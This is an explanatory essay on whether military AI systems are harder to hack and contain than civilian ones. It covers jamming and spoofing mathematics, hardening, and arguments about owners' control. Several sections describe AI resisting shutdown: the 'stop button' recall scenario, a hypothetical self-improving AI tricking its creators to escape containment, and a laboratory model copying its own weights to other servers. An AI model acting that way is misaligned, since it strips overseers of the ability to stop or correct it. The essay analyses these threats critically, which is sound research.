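# Are Military AI Systems Harder to Hack and Contain than Narrow Civilian Ones?

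## What is being compared, and what counts as stopping a system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide missiles and drones, pick out targets in camera images, sort intelligence and write software. Civilians use it to steer cars, answer questions and do tasks online. A common argument in writing on AI risk is that military systems will be much harder to stop because their designers must expect an enemy to try. The Future of Life Institute adds, in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that people could lose control of these systems as a result. Whether this is right depends on the kind of system, the method of stopping it and who is trying.

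A pilot flies a delivery drone over a radio link. Jamming that link with noise cuts the pilot off, and the drone then does whatever its maker programmed it to do, such as hover, land or fly home. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is what Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area before it strikes. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, the V2U's sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Jamming its control link should do little to it, so by that test it is far harder to stop than the delivery drone. But a decoy may still fool it, and gunfire may still bring it down. If it flies with no working radio, its own side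 cannot call it back either.

### The systems

Military AI means any AI system built for or adopted by armed forces, whether or not it controls a weapon. This includes software that predicts when an aircraft part will need servicing, and commercial products that armed forces adopt. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the kinds of AI that armed forces use, describes how the face-recognition company Clearview AI has offered its services to Ukraine. A technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual use. Weaponised AI means any AI system that a state or anyone else uses to cause harm. It can be a civilian system, such as a chatbot that a criminal uses to write malicious code.

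A narrow system does one kind of task, such as recognising vehicles. The Future of Life Institute gives facial recognition, internet search and driving a car as examples. It describes all of today's AI as narrow, in contrast to a future AI that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. General-purpose systems, such as the large language models now in wide use, fit neither category because they handle many kinds of task, whether or not they outperform people at them.

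An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, according to the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that no definition has international agreement. The American definition is based mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets rather than on how advanced the machine is.

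The label therefore covers some fairly old machines and excludes some much newer ones. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security. The American arms maker Anduril built its Altius drones to recognise and track targets and to hunt in coordinated groups, but an operator still makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, so in practice the Altius works as a semi-autonomous weapon.

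Autonomy in this sense, which concerns who picks the target, is also different from independence from a radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Knowing that a weapon is "autonomous" is therefore not much help in working out how to stop it.

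### Six ways to stop a system

A system has stopped when it no longer carries out its task, whether it is in pieces, on the ground or circling harmlessly. People can bring that about in six ways:

1. They can cut or fake its links. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, and spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. What follows depends on the system's lost-link behaviour, which is what its designers have set it to do when it can no longer hear its operator. In the version of its directive that the 2023 text replaced, the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform should not go on to choose new targets after losing contact. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertises a module with a different purpose: it keeps the drone's aim precise after the link has gone.
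2. They can break into its software. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or interfere with it, such as a radio, a maintenance port or a supplier's factory. An intruder may shut the system down or take it over. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification, can rule out some kinds of intrusion.
3. They can deceive its model. An adversarial input is one that somebody has made to cause a learned model to err. Data poisoning happens earlier: the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker with a good adversarial input never needs to enter the software, which runs exactly as its programmers wrote it and still gives the wrong answer.
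4. The owner can order it to stop. A stop command recalls, aborts or deactivates a system already in use. It needs a channel that works and a system that responds.
5. The owner can confine it. Containment means keeping a system within the places, networks and tasks its owner allows, and being able to end its operation. A drone has a body that someone can bring home. A language model may run as many copies on many servers, so limits on what it can reach matter more.
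6. They can destroy it, with a missile, a shotgun or an explosive charge on the building that houses its servers.

Some stops do not require anyone to intervene at the time. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the period and area its commander intended, the Department of Defense requires it to end the attack or get further input from an operator.

Hardening means designing a system to keep working under deliberate attack, and each measure protects against particular kinds of attack. For example, removing a drone's radio receiver prevents anyone from jamming its control link but leaves it just as vulnerable to decoys. Owners test their hardening by hiring a red team, a group of testers who attack the system for them.

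Military and civilian designers also differ in what they can accept as a safe outcome. The Pentagon's definition of failure includes any loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. It also says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target. A delivery company can accept a drone that lands at the first sign of trouble, but an army that did the same would give its enemy an easy way to switch its drones off. This is the main reason for the claim that military AI will be hard to stop, and it applies most directly to methods an enemy can use.

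### Who wants it stopped

The owner may want to stop a system because it has malfunctioned, its target has turned out to be a school bus, or a ceasefire has begun. The enemy wants to stop it because it is effective. Among third parties, a supplier may object to how a customer uses its product, a regulator may find it unlawful, and an airport may want a stray drone off its runway.

"Hard to hack" means that an enemy, or any outsider with no right to control the system, would struggle to break into it, while "hard to contain" mostly means that its owner would struggle to stop it. The argument that military AI is hard to contain because it is hard to hack needs separate evidence for that inference, since security against outsiders does not normally lock out the owner. The two properties can occur together, as in an unguided artillery shell, which has no software to break into and cannot be recalled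 once fired.

American policy makes the same distinction between the parties. In its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told the national security agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them to keep their AI controllable, which it defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. The stated aim is therefore a system that the government can stop but outsiders cannot. This does not show that engineers can build such a system, but it does show that the people buying military AI do not think they must give up control to keep the enemy out.

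The mention of commercial entities matters because suppliers have more direct control over modern AI than any other third party. When a customer uses a model that runs on its maker's servers, the maker can close the account. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must now end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, a rule that many observers read as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. They also point out that accountability for military AI now lies with the chain of command rather than outside regulators. Official policy therefore already creates a gap between military and civilian AI in how much control third parties have. Equipment can also reduce a supplier's control. The data-analysis company Palantir has delivered two of its Titan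 trucks to the US Army, which carry the hardware and software for AI targeting and need no connection to the cloud.

### Two differences in one question

To ask whether military AI is harder to stop than narrow civilian AI is to vary two things at once. One is whether the system is military or civilian, and the other is whether it is general-purpose or narrow. If a language model on a military network turned out to be harder to contain than the lane-keeping in a family car, the cause might be the military setting, the generality of the model or both. There are four combinations:

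| | Narrow | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Lane-keeping in a car, which finds the painted lines in a camera image and steers between them | A commercial AI agent, which takes a written request and carries it out by browsing, writing code and using other programs |
| Military | A missile seeker, which picks out a ship or tank in its sensor data and guides the missile to it | A language model on a classified network, which drafts reports, answers analysts' questions and writes software |

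Missile seekers have been choosing targets for some time. Wood and colleagues mention the Brimstone anti-tank missile and an American long-range anti-ship missile that can select particular targets within a group of ships. Language models on military networks are newer. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September 2026. They forbid the Pentagon's software developers to enter non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service is hosted on the department's own information systems and approved for staff use. A classified network is a stricter form of the same arrangement.

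Every finding about hacking or containment comes from one of these four boxes, and applying it to another requires a reason. Wood and colleagues argue much the same about criticism of military AI in general. Bias based on people's appearance is a serious concern for a face-recognition system but hardly arises for software that transcribes intercepted radio speech, which is more likely to have trouble with an unfamiliar dialect. For a weapon that completes the last stretch of its attack on its own, they expect the concerns to be mainly about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes.

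The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. Its requirements for anti-tamper design and deactivation therefore apply to a missile seeker but not to most uses of a language model.

Some products fall on both sides of the boundary. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines vision models that detect and track objects with a language interface that takes questions in plain English. An attacker might fool the vision models with a decoy and the language interface with a misleading document, so it makes more sense to assign each attack to the component it fools than to put the whole product in one category.

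### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Anyone can buy a car, attack its lane-keeping in a garage and publish the result, but only a few governments and their contractors can do that with a missile seeker, and they do not publish. Wood and colleagues say they had to rely on educated guesswork for the more secret systems. They found one published figure for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose AI can lock on to fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the AI on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many images would make about four to nine hours of film, and they ask whether that is enough. The comparison is loose, since carefully chosen still images can vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film. Outsiders have little to go on, and they cannot tell from the size of a training set how often the seeker locks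 on to the wrong thing.

Official audits help only a little. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. The radio station KJZZ called it "a rare look inside" in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, which is troubling because monitoring is half of what the White House means by controllability. We cannot learn from these questionnaire answers how any of the ten systems would stand up to an attack.

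Secrecy also biases the comparison by making military systems look harder to hack. Even if missiles were easier to hack than cars, far fewer attacks on them would probably be published.

Military and civilian systems also face different attackers. The Pentagon requires enough testing to give confidence that its weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", meaning opponents who study the weapon and change tactics. A carmaker worries about thieves, vandals and security researchers, few of whom have an army's jammers or budget. A system that is harder to stop can therefore be stopped more often. For example, a military drone might take ten times as much effort to bring down as a civilian one, but its attackers might put in a hundred times as much. The claim that war will produce machines nobody can stop is about effort, whereas battlefield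 reports mostly count losses. Comparing those losses with a laboratory attack on a civilian product requires knowing who was attacking, with what equipment and for how long.

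## The argument that military AI would be hard to stop

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that designers would make autonomous weapons "extremely difficult to simply 'turn off'" so that the enemy could not thwart them, and that people could plausibly lose control as a result. The institute says this risk exists even with narrow AI and grows as systems become more intelligent and autonomous.

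The institute offers no example, test or source for this claim, and does not repeat it in the fuller case against these weapons that it published later. The closest point there is in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), which calls the weapons "unpredictable by design" because their makers want them to stay a step ahead of enemy systems. But being unpredictable is different from being hard to stop, since an operator who cannot predict a drone's next turn may still be able to order it home.

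### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. In war, a system that the enemy cannot disable is worth more than one that it can, so armies will ask for such systems and designers will build them.
2. Whatever keeps the enemy from stopping a system also keeps its owner from stopping it.
3. The more autonomous a system is, the less it depends on people, and the fewer chances they have to step in.
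4. Civilian systems face no such pressure, so they stay easy to stop.

The institute explicitly claims only that armies will want weapons the enemy cannot thwart and that the risk grows with autonomy. The argument depends mostly on the further assumption that such weapons would also be hard for their owners to stop, which the institute does not argue for. Military AI could be hard to stop even if civilian AI were just as hard to stop, so the premise about civilian systems matters only to the comparison.

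### A stronger claim about self-improving AI

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable would adopt militarisation as a subgoal, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. By militarisation they mean creating the means to kill an opponent or change his will without negotiating, and adopting strategies for winning a contest for global power. Their argument extends the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that AI systems with very different final goals would come to share certain subgoals, such as gathering resources and preserving themselves, because these help with almost any goal.

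An AI whose goal has no limit in space or time, such as creating as many happy people as possible, will eventually come into conflict with the aims of states, other AI systems and ordinary people. Winning those conflicts would help it achieve more of its goal, so winning becomes a subgoal, and so does building whatever it needs to win. Turchin and Denkenberger think this applies even to a benevolent AI, which would have to reach everyone on Earth to protect them from other AIs.

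In Turchin and Denkenberger's list of the AI's enemies, its owners or creators come first because they can turn it off. To prevent that, the AI would have to break out of its containment by tricking people or finding flaws in software. Nation states come next, followed by rival research teams and rival AIs. The rivals could be close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random moments within one year, about eight hours would separate the first from the second, though they concede that most existing teams work on narrow AI. They think even an AI with more modest goals must pursue military goals for as long as the contest lasts or lose to an AI that does.

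The weapons argument needs only a designer who leaves out the off switch. This one needs a good deal more:

- The system can improve itself until it rivals states.
- Its goals have no bounds, or competitors force it to act as if they had none.
- It treats its own shutdown as an obstacle and plans around it.
- It can defeat the people who hold the switch.

None of this is true of a missile seeker. Turchin and Denkenberger set aside robots controlled by narrow AI and suggest that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI, so their chapter does not support the institute's remark that the risk exists even with narrow systems.

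The argument also does not show that military AI is harder to stop than civilian AI, since the drive would arise in both. For the early stages, it implies the opposite. An AI that rebelled would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict because escaping favours a small, agile program, while self-improvement takes a large one and a lot of attention. An AI whose owners help it avoids this problem. Turchin and Denkenberger expect those owners to be military or military-minded, so a military AI would at first have less reason than others to resist the people in charge of it. It might still turn on them after they had won together.

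*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also attributes the difficulty to the system's capability. It argues that traditional weapons have kill switches or human oversight, whereas a sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) might recognise any control mechanism as an obstacle and get round it. On that view, a civilian AGI would be harder to stop than a conventional missile.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, AI systems had shown the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what the experimenters had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers when it had the chance. The report judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. It also found that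 the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements date quickly.

### The "stop button" claim

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) apply the idea of resistance to shutdown to weapons. They address the draft text of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, which stresses human control. They read the draft as assuming that operators can always intervene. They challenge this assumption with the "stop button problem", in which an AI system may resist a shutdown or override if it treats the order as interference with its mission.

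Colijn and Podar give a hypothetical example in which a tense situation calms down and commanders try to recall a unit. The system's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it interprets the recall as contradicting that objective and carries on. Colijn and Podar report no test or incident in which a weapon did this. The source they cite, *Corrigibility*, is a theoretical paper from 2015 about how to design an AI that would accept correction. Their conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons goes well beyond this illustration.

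The illustration does identify a real design mistake, which is to send the recall order to the same software that pursues the objective, as one more input to its decisions. If a separate circuit cuts the motor when the order arrives, the software has no role in whether the order is carried out. The illustration also assumes software general enough to interpret an order in light of a mission. A narrow seeker that matches shapes to a stored list cannot do that, although a language model directing a group of drones perhaps could.

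### What armies want and what they get

There is good evidence that armies want systems the enemy cannot disable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how fear of jamming leads planners to develop weapons that can keep fighting when cut off from human control. Russia's V2U drone is one such weapon.

The American government has the same worry about its suppliers, that they have too much control over its military's AI systems. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a risk to its supply chain. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says* reports that government lawyers told a court the company could try to disable its technology, or alter its model's behaviour, before or during a military operation if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. An appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026. *Appeals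 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users asked for. Anthropic had won a parallel case in August, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's wider ban on the company as "slim".

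A military may want a system that resists attack and still not get one. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, a 2021 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler on Schneier on Security, cites a Government Accountability Office review of five weapons programmes. In three of them, the Pentagon had left cybersecurity requirements out of the contracts, which gave contractors little reason to spend money on protection.

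### Keeping the enemy out without locking out the owner

An owner's stop command and an enemy's forged one may arrive on the same frequency and in the same format. The system can still tell them apart if the owner holds a secret that the enemy lacks. For example, the system can require an abort code that only the owner can produce.

Limiting where a weapon can be accessed from can keep attackers out, just as a secret can. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* recommends keeping weapons on isolated networks that malicious outsiders could not reach. The owner's staff work inside those networks, so they lose little control. The premise that shutting out the enemy also shuts out the owner is therefore false as a general rule.

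Defences that remove a channel instead of guarding it, such as taking out a drone's radio receiver, reduce the owner's control as well as the enemy's access. Speed and armour would also hinder an owner who had to shoot down his own runaway missile. Control that relies on a secret, such as a password, fails when jamming drowns out the message containing it or when everyone who knew it is dead. Whether hardening reduces the owner's control therefore depends on which defence the designer chose, and a buyer can check that before signing the contract.

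### Autonomy and obedience

Wood and colleagues distinguish two uses of AI in weapons that complete the last stretch of an attack alone. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within narrow limits its operators have already set. In the other, the AI takes over when the link to the operators fails, so the mission can continue. They see this as a fallback, not as an attempt to build fully autonomous weapons.

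The fallback still leaves a period when nobody can recall the weapon, and the enemy chooses when it starts by switching on a jammer. This is the best case for the institute's argument, because the designers' answer to jamming lets the weapon carry on without its owner. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* overstates the case when it describes human control as impossible without GPS. A drone uses GPS to find its position and receives orders over a separate link, which the enemy may not be jamming.

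People still have to fuel, arm and launch a weapon that has no pilot. A loitering drone that does not respond to a recall command will come down when its battery or fuel runs out, which limits how long it can stay out of its owner's control, but not what it may hit in the meantime. Software does not run out of fuel, which is one reason Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about losing control of autonomous cyber-weapons.

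Commanders also want obedience, which makes them less likely to keep giving up control for the sake of autonomy. A weapon that disregards a recall can wreck a ceasefire or kill its own side. During the dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon official said that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in Thubron, *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*). An organisation that objects so strongly to a supplier's veto is unlikely to want a machine that can refuse its orders. The Pentagon's spokesperson also said that it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). That assurance is weaker evidence, because the Pentagon was at the same time refusing contract terms that would have ruled out such weapons.

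Militaries that want obedient AI are not guaranteed to get it either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and a source close to the company told Shah that they behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also describes targeting systems that already make decisions faster than people can verify them. Even a working off switch may be of little use if an officer learns of the mistake after the strike.

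More obedient machines could also remove a safeguard, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war because people had enough control over the weapons, and asks whether military AI could permit such disobedience. It expects commanders to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper machines, and proposes that each country press its adversaries to keep people in charge. A commander could easily stop a weapon that obeys every command from the top, but his subordinates could not stop it if he gave a terrible order. The premise that autonomy reduces dependence on people is therefore more convincing when applied to subordinates than to commanders.

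### Civilian systems have enemies too

Criminals and hostile governments attack civilian technology all the time. Schneier and Wheeler list cars, medical devices, power plants and fuel pipelines among the targets. The Future of Life Institute warns elsewhere in the same introduction to AI that a crash or a hack matters far more in a car, a pacemaker, an automated trading system or a power grid than in a laptop.

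Fraud detection is a contest much like the one between weapons and countermeasures. A bank trains a model to spot stolen cards, thieves change how they spend, and the bank retrains the model. Thieves would switch the model off if they could, so the bank has every reason to make that difficult. The bank also keeps its own ability to switch the model off, which doesn't seem to conflict with stopping thieves from doing so.

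Switching off is not a safe outcome for some civilian devices. A pacemaker that shut down at the first sign of interference could kill its patient, so its makers face the problem the institute describes for weapons, because the device must resist strangers and still respond to a doctor. Civilian systems do face easier conditions in one respect, since few must work through military jamming or survive a missile. The difference is one of degree and varies widely between products, so a pacemaker may have more in common with a missile than with a delivery drone.

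### The view that weapons software is ordinary software

The argument assumes that designers who expect attacks will succeed in preventing them. Olejnik, a security researcher, writes that weapons systems "almost certainly contain vulnerabilities" and that nothing in his experience suggests otherwise. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking Weapons Systems*, also sees no reason to believe that their software has fewer flaws than any other. He and Wheeler later wrote that many military systems share the weaknesses of commercial products because they contain the same foreign chips and code, although sensitive systems use some chips from trusted American factories.

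Both men rely partly on official audits, including one that found that Pentagon testers routinely discovered serious flaws in weapons under development. Olejnik adds that weapons are harder to patch. A faulty update could be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile, rather than just inconvenient as in an email system, so engineers have reason to change the software cautiously, and known flaws may remain unfixed for longer.

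An attacker can exploit a flaw only if they can reach it. Olejnik concedes much on this point, citing a report from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, according to which weapons have very few points of access because they have limited connections and use unusual technologies. Schneier replies that more and more weapons software is accessible over the internet. Olejnik also points to the supply chain, where someone could tamper with a part at the factory instead of breaking into the finished weapon. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, objected that the comparison should be like for like. He expects the flight software of a military aircraft to resemble that of an airliner, and both to be far better tested than a one-dollar phone app.

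These replies are consistent if we distinguish how many flaws a system has from how hard they are to reach. A missile's software may be as faulty as a car's and still be harder to hack, because the car has a mobile connection and the missile sits in a guarded bunker. This protection weakens as armies connect their weapons to networks.

If Schneier and Olejnik are right, an owner is less likely to have a weapon that nobody can break into. But an intruder could take over the weapon and lock the owner out. Better security would make that less likely, so an army that left its weapons poorly secured to keep them easy to stop could end up with less control over them.

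## Cutting or faking the signals a machine depends on

A remotely flown drone usually relies on three radio signals: the pilot's commands, the video it sends back, and navigation satellite broadcasts. An enemy can interfere with all three from a distance, without breaking into the drone's software. Armies were jamming and faking radio signals long before they flew drones in large numbers, and most of today's defences against these attacks are also older than the machines they protect.

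### How jamming works

A receiver can pick out a message only if the wanted signal is strong enough compared with the noise on the same frequency. A jammer adds noise. In free space, the power that reaches the drone falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. If the jammer and the operator have equal antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is therefore:

J/S = (P_J / R_J²) / (P_S / R_S²)

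P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and R_J and R_S are their distances from the drone.

Suppose an operator transmits with 1 watt from 5 kilometres away from a drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from it. The jammer has ten times the power, and being five times closer multiplies that advantage by 25, so its noise reaches the drone 250 times as strong as the operator's signal. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 250 is about 24 dB. The operator would need a 250-watt transmitter to match the jammer's strength at the drone.

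A more practical remedy is spread spectrum, which sends the message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs. The drone can reassemble the message because it has the pattern used to spread it, while a jammer without that pattern has to spread its power over much of the band. The benefit, called process gain, is the width of the band used divided by the width the message needs. *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a 100-bit-per-second signal spread over 10 megahertz, which has a gain of 100,000, or 50 dB.

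In the example above, a gain of 20 dB would weaken the jamming a hundredfold, but the noise would still be 2.5 times as strong as the signal, and the link would fail. A gain of 30 dB would cut the noise to a quarter of the signal's strength, which is low enough for a radio with good error correction to work.

That success depends on the drone staying a kilometre from the jammer. If it flies to within 200 metres, the ratio rises to 6,250, or 38 dB, and even the better radio loses the link. Russian forces protect valuable equipment in roughly this way, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers. Portable jammers create a bubble of about 200 to 300 metres around the equipment, and larger ones with their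 own generators disrupt much wider areas.

Video is also harder to protect from jamming than steering commands because it contains far more data. Spreading a video feed of 5 million bits per second over 100 megahertz gives a gain of only 13 dB. However, to jam the video, the enemy has to overpower the signal at the pilot's receiver, which is usually further from the enemy than the drone is.

Jamming reveals the jammer's position and can disrupt friendly drones. In Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, one soldier says his unit often sends one drone to destroy the jammer before the others follow. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that his own side's jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian aircraft.

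### Faking a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. It needs four satellites to find its three coordinates and correct its own clock. The signals are very faint by the time they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. A spoofer sends imitations that match the real signals, raises their power until the receiver follows them, and then shifts their timing. An error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres.

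In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin faked the satellite navigation signals received by a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From several hundred metres away, they made the hovering helicopter's receiver report that it was climbing. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to stop it from hitting the ground. The researchers did not need to break into the helicopter's software or control link.

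That helicopter used the open civilian signals of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), whose format is public so that anyone can build a receiver. The encrypted military signals follow a pattern generated from a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid imitation. The attacker can still record the real signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, which is called meaconing. Receivers near the second place then calculate that they are at the first. The copies arrive later than the originals, so a receiver with a good clock may detect them. Encryption does not stop jamming, because an attacker can drown out the signals with noise without having to imitate them.

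It also protects only troops who have the right receivers. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, it had to suspend this during the 1991 Gulf War because its forces had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones.

The best-known claim of spoofing a military drone is disputed. In December 2011, Iranian television showed an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the American press that specialists had jammed its control link, forcing it onto autopilot, and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published conclusive evidence. The Iranian account would require the drone to have accepted unencrypted or replayed signals, which is possible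 but would be a surprising weakness in such a secret aircraft. The Texas test shows that spoofing can bring down a drone that relies on civilian signals, but there is no equally good public evidence that it can bring down one that uses military signals.

### Protecting the radio and the navigation

In frequency hopping, a form of spread spectrum, the radios at both ends jump between frequencies in a secret shared order, which defeats a jammer that covers only one frequency. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, combat radios typically hop 50 to 500 times a second, which a fast jammer nearby may be able to follow, while those that hop 10,000 times a second or more can defeat even large jammers. NATO's Link 16 data network combines hopping with another form of spreading and can tolerate jamming about 36.5 dB stronger than its signal, well above the 24 dB in the example. Hopping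 requires more complicated equipment, and both ends must stay synchronised. It also does little to hide the transmitter, so an enemy who can't jam the link may still find the operator and shell him.

Bluetooth headphones hop between frequencies too, so the technique itself is not a military advantage. Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when the army was fighting enemies with few jammers. The X2 used fixed frequencies and, as Skydio's staff told CSIS, did badly against Russian jamming in 2022. Its successor, the X10D, is harder to jam and can fly without GPS, although Skydio designed it mainly for commercial and public-safety customers.

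Ukrainian and Russian crews have also moved to frequencies that the enemy's jammers do not cover. In 2023 most of their first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target, used two bands around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 the drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. Some drones carry SIM cards and receive commands over Ukraine's commercial mobile networks. Jamming those networks would also cut off the Ukrainian soldiers and civilians who use them.

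Engineers can keep a satellite receiver working despite jamming by giving it an antenna with several elements and combining their outputs so that noise from a particular direction cancels out. The defender then needs jammers in more directions than the antenna can cancel. Russia has fitted such antennas to its glide bombs, which steer by satellite and need no AI. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) reports on an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, which says that these antennas have gone from four elements to 16 and that some bombs carry two antennas.

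Texty's journalists used satellite images to compare two parts of the front. In 2025, bombs near Selydove hit the tree lines where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as random strikes would have. In 2026, near Mala Tokmachka, the figure was between about 2 and 3.5 times. The bombs appear to have become more accurate, but the two places and periods also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the antennas.

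Inertial navigation works without satellites. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure each turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. The system receives no radio signals that an attacker could jam or spoof. But its position estimate drifts, because a constant error a in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½at² after a time t. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts a drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Sensors accurate enough to avoid this can cost far more than a small drone.

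A camera can correct the drift by tracking how features on the ground move from one frame to the next, or by matching them to a stored map. The drone also doesn't rely on a satellite signal that attackers could block or fake, but it needs extra computing power and a clear view of the ground. Skydio's system first worked only below 30 metres because the view from higher up did not contain enough usable detail, but the company later extended it to 300 metres. Darkness, fog, snow and open water make camera navigation harder.

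### Replacing the radio with a cable

A drone can also trail a hair-thin optical fibre that carries the commands and the video. The enemy then has no radio signal to jam or to trace back to the pilot. The drone can also fly into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, documented Russian FPV drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian engineers had copied the idea within a week, according to Molloy. One Ukrainian manufacturer told her his company had built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 then.

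The cable's drawbacks are mostly physical. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less room for explosives or batteries, and the fibre can catch on trees. In Russia's Kursk region, drones had to slow down in dense vegetation, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Typical ranges in January 2026 were 15 to 25 kilometres, though some crews reached 40 or 50. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes badly wound spools and whole deliveries of defective drones.

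Cost may also limit the use of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, so the cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000. Some manufacturers have therefore returned to wireless control or turned to Starlink satellite terminals at about $300. Starlink's operator can switch off the service, so drones that rely on it are again dependent on a supplier.

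Estimates of how many drones use fibre vary widely:

- **Ukraine, whole front, January 2026:** no more than 15% of drones, according to an official at a military analysis centre who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda.
- **Ukraine's National Guard, September 2026:** 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports.
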